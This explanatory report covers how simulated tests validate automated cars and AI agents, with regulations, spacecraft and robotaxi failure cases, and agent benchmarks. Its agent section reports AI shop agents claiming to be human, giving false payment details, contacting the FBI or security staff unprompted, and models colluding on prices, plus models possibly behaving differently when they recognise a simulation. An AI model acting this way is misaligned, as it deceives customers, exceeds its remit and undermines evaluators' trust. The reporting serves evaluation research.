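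For automated valet parking, the EU has since chosen a stricter approach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removes the limit on the number of these systems, lists test scenarios, and has the approval authority set the pass-or-fail criteria. One test places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for instance behind a curve on a ramp. But the manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. A system that can't detect a crawling child could therefore be tested with a larger object. The regulation also requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so the authority would have grounds to object if it noticed the problem.

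UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also centres on a safety case. Koopman, who warned about the heavy tail of rare surprises, was its principal author. It lists what the safety case must address and common mistakes to avoid, and it calls for independent assessment. It does not prescribe particular road tests or set a maximum crash rate.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, covers the simulation itself, not the safety of the whole product. NASA developed it after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers had used a program to estimate the damage from a piece of foam, but the program's test data came from pieces hundreds of times smaller. Under the standard, analysts rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the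 uncertainty of the results. The ratings show a decision-maker where the evidence is weak. For example, a simulator with excellent code but no matched tests gets a high rating for verification and a low one for validation.

| Rule or standard | Legal force | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | binding on the parties that apply it | the manufacturer proposes, the authority judges |
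| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | only through national law | the same, unless national law adds limits |
| EU 2022/1426 | binding in the EU | the manufacturer defines and justifies, the authority judges |
| EU rules for valet parking | binding in the EU | the authority sets the pass-or-fail criteria |
| UL 4600 | voluntary | the developer, with independent assessment |
| NASA-STD-7009 | for NASA's own programmes | the programme that uses the results |

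### The American position

The United States voted for the global regulation, but Sidley thinks it will almost certainly not copy the regulation into American law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. No federal standard yet specifies how a manufacturer can show that its driving simulator is credible.

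NHTSA is working towards fixed tests instead. In Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, describes plans for "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether a vehicle meets the requirements. He wants to finish the rules before the end of President Trump's current term. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them. A month earlier it had withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. It is also updating its 2017 guidance, and Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a workshop on automated-driving rules for 1 and 2 December.

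The American standard for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars illustrates what fixed tests can do. It includes tests at up to about 62 miles per hour (100 km/h), nearly twice the highest speed in the braking dossier, according to Jacob (2026) in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. In preliminary tests, NHTSA found that model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. In November 2026, it proposed giving most manufacturers until September 2031 to comply, two years later than the previous deadline.

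### Who should set the tolerance

The best argument for flexible criteria is that no single tolerance suits every claim. An error of 1 m is acceptable for the braking car because 2.1 m of clear road remain in the hardest case, but it would make the simulation worthless for a car parking 30 cm from a wall. If a regulator set one limit for both, it would be either stricter than the braking claim needs or dangerously loose for parking. Fixed scenarios also let developers tune a car to the test, much as a policy can learn the quirks of its simulator. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supports the global regulation's focus on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements.

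However, the manufacturer proposes the tolerance, builds the simulator, chooses most of the tests and writes the argument. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), by the suppliers' association CLEPA, says that the association's experts helped to draft the rules. In a letter about American policy, quoted in Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026), a truck drivers' association objects to relying on "unverified assurances from industry".

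A tolerance can look reasonable and still be too large. Suppose the braking dossier allowed an error of 3 m, about 17% of the stopping distance in the hardest case. The simulator could then predict that the car stops 2.1 m short of an obstacle that the real car hits, and still pass its validation. An assessor can detect this by comparing the tolerance with the predicted gap to the obstacle. Flexible criteria therefore seem defensible when the manufacturer has to derive each tolerance from the claim and commit to it before the track tests. Industry custom alone should not be enough to justify a tolerance.

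Selective evidence is harder to detect, because a dossier can contain 20 good matches and omit the bad ones. SAE's *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), a proposal from an engineering association, would let assessors name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. A few such checks help but are not enough. If a simulator's error exceeds the tolerance in 10% of cases, ten cases chosen at random have a 35% chance of including none of those failures.

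Authorities may also differ in how much they demand. Because the 1958 treaty makes an approval granted by one country count in others, a manufacturer could look for a lenient authority. To make decisions more consistent, UNECE has drafted guidance on interpreting both instruments, and on 15 October 2026 experts held a first workshop on putting the instruments into practice. China is taking another route with a national regulation that, it told the UN working group, builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions, as UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records.

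## Failures in conditions that testing had left out or misjudged

The braking dossier ends with a list of conditions its simulations do not cover. After a failure, an investigator reconstructs such a list by working backwards from what happened to how the software interpreted the situation, and then to what the developer had simulated. The last step is usually the hardest because the developer owns the records. Inquiries into lost spacecraft sometimes publish them, but recall filings, in which manufacturers report safety defects to NHTSA, seldom include them. When a car fails, the link to a gap in its simulated tests is therefore often only an inference.

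### Schiaparelli's parachute

Schiaparelli was a lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) built to try out a Mars landing before a larger mission. On 19 October 2016 it hit the ground at about 150 metres per second. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, sets out the findings of the inquiry he chaired. The failure took about two minutes:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing beneath it, about 2.5 times a second.
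2. The swinging exceeded the range of the sensor that measures rotation, and the sensor raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed a steady rotation at the highest measurable rate, although the lander was really swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which is almost upside down.
3. A radar measured the distance r to the ground. The software calculated the altitude as r cos θ, where θ is the estimated angle between the radar beam and the vertical. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so for a lander 3.7 km up the result is −3.6 km.
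4. An automatic check found that the radar and the motion data disagreed. After five seconds the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. Nothing checked whether the altitude was possible.
5. A negative altitude met the condition for dropping the parachute, so the software dropped it and started the braking engines. It was supposed to stop them once the lander's kinetic and potential energy together were low enough. The negative altitude made the total negative, so the engines stopped after three seconds and the lander fell the remaining 3.7 km.

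The engineers had simulated the descent many times with randomly varied parameters, using the only tool that could check the landing as a whole. The simulator's parachute model left out the canopy's sideways movement during inflation and the rapid changes in its area. The inquiry concluded that the changes in area alone could explain the violent swinging. After the crash, NASA ran its own, more detailed parachute model, and the rotation exceeded the sensor's range in a considerable number of cases. NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights also pointed to such behaviour, so specialists already knew about the physics missing from the simulator.

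The engineers also wrongly believed that the warning flag lasted 15 milliseconds. At an illustrative sensor limit of 200 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds of false rotation readings would add an error of 3 degrees, while an error of 165 degrees would take about 0.8 seconds. Nobody measured the flag's duration when the sensor was delivered. The project had a test bench with real electronics, but it could not feed simulated motion into the sensor, so the closed-loop tests never included the real sensor's behaviour at its limit.

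Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and that the other mistakes would then probably never have been discovered. A successful landing would have seemed to confirm the parachute model. A real test can therefore also create false confidence if the system survives an error by luck.

Before the flight, one simulated descent had shown the lander rotating at more than 150 degrees per second, but the engineers didn't look for the worst combination of conditions around that case. The project had also cancelled a high-altitude drop test. According to the inquiry, this test would not have revealed the problem, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound, and the violent forces appear well above it.

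The inquiry recommended that the next mission use a better parachute model and also a very crude one, which would stress the landing software with a force that oscillates in strength and direction. The crude model seems more useful to a tester, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the parachute. The inquiry also called for simple plausibility checks, so that the software would reject, for example, a negative altitude or a change in altitude from 3.7 km to less than zero in one second.

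### A crater on the new route

In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon. ispace (2023) reported a month later that the lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second as planned, but was still about 5 km above the surface when its software calculated its altitude as zero. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

On the way to the landing site, the lander had flown over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The measured altitude jumped as the ground dropped away. Because the measurement differed from the software's own estimate by more than the allowed amount, the software treated the sensor as faulty. From then on it ignored the altitude readings, which SpaceNews reports came from a laser rangefinder. ispace had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed.

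After completing its critical design review in February 2021, ispace changed the landing site. It ran numerous landing simulations but later found that they "did not adequately incorporate the lunar environment on the navigation route". This account comes from ispace, not an independent inquiry, but the company had little to gain from admitting the shortcoming.

ispace doesn't describe the simulated terrain in detail. If it was fairly flat, a sudden jump of 3 km in the altitude reading could only have been a sensor fault, and a filter that rejected the reading would have been doing its job. Every simulated landing would then have counted in favour of the filter. The rim made the same rule wrong. ispace planned to change the software and to widen the range of its simulations for the next two missions.

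Both landers had a working altimeter, but their software calculated a wrong estimate. The designers of both had assumed that if the two disagreed, the altimeter was at fault. Tolker-Nielsen notes that Schiaparelli's designers considered only radar failures and never questioned the estimated orientation. A tester can look for this mistake without knowing anything about parachutes or craters, by taking every check that compares two values and adding an error first to one and then to the other.

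### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco next to a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing ahead against the signal walked out of the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the taxi, which hit her at about 30 km/h. The taxi stopped, then drove on for about 6 m with her trapped underneath.

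Cruise (2024) released a report by the consultancy Exponent, which investigated the technical causes for the company and found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault. After a frontal collision with a person, the software was supposed to make the taxi do an emergency stop and stay there, but after a side collision it was supposed to make the taxi pull over out of traffic.

The software worked out where the impact had occurred from the last tracked position of whatever the taxi had hit. The woman was so close to the taxi that the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. The taxi moved off again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

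The woman's body was holding the taxi back and making its wheels turn at different rates. The taxi eventually stopped because its software treated this as a malfunction. According to a law firm's report to Cruise, cited in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m.

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had commanded the brakes when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It commanded them about half a second later. Human drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent thinks a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. The taxi then dragged her, but Exponent says an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

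Koopman thinks this is too lenient on the taxi, because the danger was visible earlier. While the woman was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be out of its way in time. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked these paths only against the taxi's route, not against each other.

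The recall documents do not establish whether Cruise had ever simulated such a case. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) gives the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported", and describes only simulations run after the crash. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who thought it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such an accident. These remarks suggest, but don't prove, that nobody had put the case on a list of scenarios. Even if someone had, a simulator whose road users never collide with one another couldn't have run it.

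Cruise then spent about three weeks searching its driving records and simulating similar situations. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of the defect. The company's chief executive had called the accident an "extremely rare event". That description is fair for a single car, but the recall covered 950 units. If each drove 100 miles a day, together they would cover 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years.

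Cruise updated its collision-detection software and reported that, with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. Koopman recommends a broader change, having the car wait briefly for a remote assistant before moving after any collision. This would also cover accidents that the software misreads in a new way. In this accident the assistants connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving.

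### Waymo's buses, police signals and closed lanes

Waymo's recent failures involve ordinary road situations, although its learned world model can generate tornadoes and elephants. A Reuters report from November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, says its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road.

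In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for this defect. It said it had already updated the software in all of them by November. NHTSA found that most of the violations happened after that, and in November 2026 it opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to find out why. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Another failure involved a police officer directing traffic by hand. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, a Waymo car recognized the officer's signal and stopped, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that the software did not keep obeying the signal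 while the officer was out of sight. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May 2026 and the start of the software updates to mid-September. Waymo completed the updates on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

According to Tiền Phong, eight Waymo cars drove into closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after failing to identify closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could operate, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones on 9 November, and Waymo added restrictions over the next two days.

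California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department also cited an incident in which a car tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic. Waymo stopped using motorways elsewhere in the United States too, and on 19 November it filed recalls over the problems with closed lanes and hand signals.

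Reports disagree about the number of vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and Tiền Phong both give 4,488, which Tiền Phong says includes two generations of the driving system. The Machine Record mentions a report that gives 3,871. The higher figure seems more reliable because Tiền Phong and AutoSpies both give it in accounts of the filings themselves.

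None of these accounts describes what Waymo had simulated, but they do show what a test would have needed to include. The car in the hand-signal crash had stopped correctly, and NHTSA describes the school-bus defect as passing the bus after initially slowing or stopping. A simulated test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass in both cases. Likewise, a collision test of Cruise's car that ended at the first stop would have missed the dragging. To find these failures, a test has to continue after the car has apparently done the right thing, and in the police case something also has to block the view.

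### Sorting the causes

These failures have different kinds of causes, and each kind needs a different correction to the test.

| Cause | In the braking example | Case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant condition is absent | no icy roads | ispace: the terrain on the route | the company's own analysis |
| A parameter is wrong | friction of 0.8 instead of 0.7 | Schiaparelli: the duration of the warning flag | inquiry |
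| An interaction is missing | hard braking tilts the camera | Schiaparelli: the parachute's changing area swings the lander | inquiry |
| | | Cruise: two other road users collide | inferred |
| The system or setting changes after validation | new tyres after the track tests | ispace: the landing site | the company's own analysis |
| The system recognizes the condition but responds wrongly | the car detects ice but brakes no earlier | Waymo: police signals, and at least some of the school buses | the defect from filings and NHTSA, the gap in testing inferred |

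A tester can correct a parameter by measuring it, and can add a missing condition to the scenarios if the simulator can represent it. Adding a missing interaction takes more work because someone has to change the simulator's equations. Schiaparelli's engineers found that running the old simulator with more random variation doesn't help. Testers also need a rule for which tests to repeat when something changes after validation. The new lunar landing site, for example, made the earlier simulations less relevant even though the lander hadn't changed.

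A wrong response can pass a test even when the simulator is accurate. Cruise's software was supposed to pull over after a side collision. If the pass criterion had been "the car clears the road after a minor collision", a realistic simulation of the accident might have recorded the pullover as a success. Better physics won't solve this problem, the first of those Smith described in 1985, because the specification doesn't capture what people wanted.

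Most of the cases also have more than one cause. Schiaparelli's inquiry lists four, including weak checks on the sensor at delivery, and mentions a constant shortage of money and pressure to meet the launch date. Cruise's taxi started moving again only because it had misread the impact and its map was also mislabelled. An investigator who stops at the first plausible cause will leave the others uncorrected, and they may contribute to another failure.

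### What it means when a failure comes back

Developers naturally test a fix on the cases that revealed the failure. Suppose Waymo had rebuilt the 19 Austin violations in a simulator and the updated software had handled them all correctly. If those 19 were a random sample of such encounters, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the software fails in fewer than about 15% of them. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week could still pass almost 150 of them illegally. Cruise's statement that its updated taxi would have remained stopped on 2 October concerns a single case.

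The 19 recorded cases are not a random sample, and a developer can adjust the software until it passes exactly those cases. The developer should therefore vary them, for instance by moving the bus, the student and the parked cars, and set some variations aside until the fix is finished.

Before testing a fix in simulation, engineers should check that the old software fails in the simulator the way it did on the road. If it passes, the simulator lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new software is not evidence that the fix works. Even a useful simulator will lack some causes of failure. In the example of 100 matched scenarios, the simulator missed six of the 15 real failures, so a fix that made every simulated run pass could leave all six in place.

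The school-bus violations show that Waymo's first fix was incomplete and that any tests behind it had missed something, but the fix may still have helped. Suppose the cars passed 20 of 1,000 stopped buses before the update and 30 of 4,000 after it. Most of the violations would have come after the update, even though the rate had fallen from 2% to 0.75%. To judge whether the fix helped, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because citations depend on somebody recording the violation, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

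The restriction of 6 November tried to keep the cars away from closed lanes without changing how they behaved in them. This works only if the company knows where the closures are, so the restriction also needs testing. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four or five days, so three on one day, three days later, was no sign of improvement. The three may not be independent failures, because all the cars run similar software and the same closure can cause more than one of them to fail. Keeping the cars off motorways altogether is a cruder restriction, but it does not depend on recognizing cones.

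### Waymo's crash record

Waymo answers such cases by pointing to its overall record. The Straits Times reports the company's claim that its technology does better than statistically comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries. Nothing in the recalls contradicts this. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and one collision from the hand-signal defect. It also describes recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety. Monitoring after release worked as it should when the company restricted its cars after eight incidents in which nobody was hurt.

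A large fleet can also test the claim by counting injuries. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it takes about 161 million miles to show that a car causes fewer injuries than human drivers if its rate is really 20% lower, and fewer miles if the difference is larger. If each of the 4,488 vehicles drives 100 miles a day, the fleet covers that distance in a year. The equivalent comparison of deaths takes 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 67 years to drive. Outsiders who want to check the result need to examine the data on human drivers as closely as Waymo's. The human benchmark has to come from similar streets at similar hours and allow for unreported crashes.

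However, a low average crash rate is weak evidence about any one defect. The eleven entries into closed lanes caused no crashes, so they don't affect the crash rate. Yet with no collisions in eleven entries, the chance of a collision at each entry could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence, and the people in a closed lane are often road workers on foot. California's regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on the motorway, which can be true even if Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

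## Building test environments for general AI agents

Waymo's cars have one job, and even that involves more situations than anyone can list. An AI agent here means a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. Its users may ask it to do jobs as different as canceling a flight, repairing a program or running a shop. The model works in a loop, in which it receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, calls a tool such as a web search or an email program, and uses the result to choose the next call.

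Testing an unfamiliar agent on real bookings and mailboxes risks other people's money and private data, and the test can't be repeated under identical conditions. Testers therefore build an artificial environment. A simulated user, usually a second language model with a written role, makes requests and answers questions. Mock services accept the same commands as a real booking system or mail server but change nothing outside the test. Prepared files, databases or websites contain the task material, and an automatic grader decides whether the agent succeeded.

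τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has all of these. In one task, a language model plays a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The agent looks up and changes orders in a mock database, following the shop's written policy, and the grader compares the final state of the database with the expected one.

### From brake commands to tool calls

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such environments as partially observable Markov decision processes, the same model used for the braking car. According to this survey, methods for checking that an environment works correctly are well established, but there is much less research on how to measure its fidelity to the real world.

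Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the possible mismatches by four elements of this model.

| Element | Braking car | AI agent | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | camera images | messages, web pages, results from tools | the test is in English, but users write in Chinese |
| Action | brake commands | tool calls | the test has one search tool, but the company has several with similar names |
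| Transition | the car slows down | the tool responds, and files or records change | the mock service always answers, but the real one times out or returns half the data |
| Reward | 1 for stopping in time | the grader's score | the grader counts correct results but ignores delays and fees |

In measurements Liu and colleagues cite for the language mismatch, GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% with English instructions and 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the program expected English. To predict an agent's overall error rate from these figures, a tester would also need to know how many of its users write in Chinese.

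They define the performance gap without the absolute value, as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π),

where ψ_s and ψ_r are the same measure, such as the success rate, in the simulated and real environments. A positive gap in success rates therefore means that the test was too easy.

### Simulated users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by replacing τ-bench's simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 participants to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the grader stayed the same throughout.

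Human customers wrote less and revealed information more slowly than GPT-4o did when it played the same role. In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in polite full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. People were also more likely to become blunt or accusing, while the simulated customers tended to suggest an alternative.

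The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. At that highest rate, its failure rate was 22.2%, compared with 36.4% with people, so a tester using that simulator would miss at least 39% of the failures that occur with people. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

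A simulated user that sounds more human does not necessarily give more accurate success rates. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-235B scored 60.8 out of 100 for communication style and GPT-4o scored 31.5. But when tasks were grouped by difficulty, success rates with Qwen3-235B differed from those with human customers by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o. Batches of human customers differed from one another by 8.1 points. As with camera images for cars, testers have to measure separately how a simulated user affects test results.

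Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person can also make its results less accurate. On 50 tasks, researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, show frustration and vary its tone. It became less polite, as intended, but also expressed too much uncertainty, and its average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

### Whether the grader is right

After each conversation, participants judged whether the agent had completed the task. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed to be successes, and 33% of those it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. These percentages imply that the participants' judgments differed from the grader's on about 47% of the 495 human conversations. Comparing only the overall success rates would hide most of this disagreement, because the grader passed 315 conversations and the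 participants considered about 338 successful.

The grader wasn't necessarily wrong every time. A customer may leave satisfied even though the agent changed the wrong record, or may count a refusal as a failure even though the shop's policy required it. The benchmark also has known errors in its tasks and scoring. A collision is enough to show that the braking car failed, but testers of an agent have to decide whether success means a correct database, a satisfied customer or both, and make sure the grader measures that.

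Asking a language model to judge the conversations instead introduces other errors. GPT-5.1 scored the agent much higher than people did on seeming human, but slightly lower on completing the task.

The study used paid participants in the United States, who played a role and had no money of their own at stake. Customers who were really missing a refund might be less patient, which would make the true gap larger.

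### Changing the environment so that a working method fails

Even a perfectly simulated user leaves the rest of the environment untested. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Their method, AGNI, creates harder versions of existing tasks:

1. Let a capable model solve a task, and use its successful attempts to identify something it relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder.
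2. Change the environment so that this no longer holds, for instance by making the folder read-only, but keep the instructions and the grader.
3. Check that the original reference solution now fails and that an adapted one succeeds.
4. Run the capable model again, and keep the task only if the model solves it at least once by adapting to the change, without exploiting the grader.

They tested seven models on three sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task.

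| Task set | Number of pairs | Average success, original | Average success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

The changes also affected the ranking. On the original Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 94.5% of attempts and Kimi-2.6 in 92.7%. On the changed tasks, GPT-5.4-mini fell to 61.9% and Kimi-2.6 to 74.7%. Someone choosing an agent for an office whose software changes often would have picked the worse one from the original test. (GPT-5.5's own results may be flattering, because it was the model that decided which tasks counted as solvable.)

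Many agents noticed that something was wrong but did not respond usefully. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of all attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. When the instructions described the change but not how to handle it, the models recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. A company that knows how its systems differ from the test environment should therefore describe those differences to the agent.

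These results measure how well agents adapt, not how often they will fail in use, because testers deliberately broke something in every changed task. If 5% of real tasks contained such a change, the average success rate for the first set would fall from 84.1% to 82.6%, not to 53.4%. To turn the results into a failure rate, a tester needs to know how often such changes really occur, as with the cut-ins in accelerated driving tests.

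### A simulated business and a real one

The experiments so far involve tasks that an agent can finish in one session. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine over many weeks. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It searched the web for products, ordered them from wholesalers by email and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about the real companies.

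The simulation used a formula to calculate how much customers bought. For each product, GPT-4o supplied a reference price, a basic sales figure and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. For example, if a drink sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% cuts sales by 30%, to seven cans. The simulation also adjusted sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, and added random noise.

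Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours ended with $844. But the model's results varied widely, and its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, it tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived, announced that the business was closing, and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee continued.

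The two researchers founded Andon Labs, which then worked with Anthropic, Claude's developer, on a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent ran the shop for about a month and lost money.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | a sales formula | Anthropic employees, who could message the agent |
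| Wholesalers | GPT-4o | Andon Labs staff, which the agent was not told |
| Restocking | a second AI agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Length | up to 2,000 messages, five runs per model | about a month, once |

Employees talked the agent into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. Vending-Bench could not have revealed these failures in any number of runs, because it calculates sales with a formula and has no customers who could ask for discounts or receive wrong payment details. In the office, the agent also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer, and tried to alert Anthropic's security staff when employees objected. Vending-Bench had shown a similar breakdown, in the run where the agent tried to contact the FBI.

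The two tests don't measure a performance gap, because they used different models and instructions and ran for different lengths of time. The shop was also not entirely real, since the agent's email program could not send real messages, so the test gives little evidence about dealing with actual wholesalers. The customers were unusual too, because many immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

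Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies. None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Andon Labs acknowledges that constant attempts to trick the agents may make the tests somewhat less realistic, but accepts this because the attempts expose weaknesses.

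Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models with better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks in a second phase. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. But employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made the agent's task easier. Real environments change during a test, so before-and-after comparisons in them are less reliable than repeated runs in a simulator.

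Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the simulation that runs for a simulated year and includes some of the difficulties of real business, such as dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, and the models tried to coordinate their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests with online shops and a supermarket. The newer Vending-Bench scores are so much better that the 2025 results are a poor guide to current agents, but the newer scores still come from a simulator. AI Engineer (2026) reports that Andon Labs has opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a simulation.

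### Practices that carry over

Varying the environment, the idea behind domain randomization, works for agents as well as robots. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 tasks. When they replaced half of the tasks with versions changed by AGNI, the model's success rate on new AGNI-changed tasks rose from 11.1% to between 27.6% and 29.5%, and its success rate on ordinary tasks changed little. On tasks from another benchmark, however, it rose only from 2.7% to 5.0% at best. Because AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, the larger gain partly reflects the model learning to handle AGNI's kind of change.

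Variations for agents have to be chosen differently. A developer can pick road friction at random from a range of numbers, and every value gives a possible road. But a random change to a computer's files may make no difference to the task or make it impossible, so AGNI has to check each change individually.

Paired real trials also work for general agents. The tester gives the same version of the agent the same task twice, once with a simulated user and mock services and once with a real person and real services. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The tester can use these pairs to correct the simulated success rate with the same estimator, if they select the pairs at random or weight them. The tester should adapt the method by having several people attempt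 each task, because people vary more than roads do, and has to prevent real harm, for example with test accounts or low spending limits.

A credibility assessment for an agent has to state the intended use, assumptions and limits, as one for a car does. It also has to record which model simulated the user. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 as the simulated customer in τ-bench would raise the average error in success rates from 9.6 to 17.2 percentage points, even though GPT-5.1 is newer. If the provider updates the model that simulates the user, the tester has to repeat the comparison with human users.

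### An office agent on a mock mail server

Suppose a company wants an agent to send quotes to its clients. The claim to be tested is that when an employee asks the agent to send a client's current quote, it sends the right file to the right person exactly once. The agent passes all 300 tests on a mock mail server. The tester then lists the assumptions built into the mock environment.

| Assumption | How it could be false | Real check |
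|---|---|---|
| The server confirms every message it delivers | the connection drops after delivery, and the agent sends the message again | interrupt the connection to a real server at different moments, and count the copies in a test mailbox |
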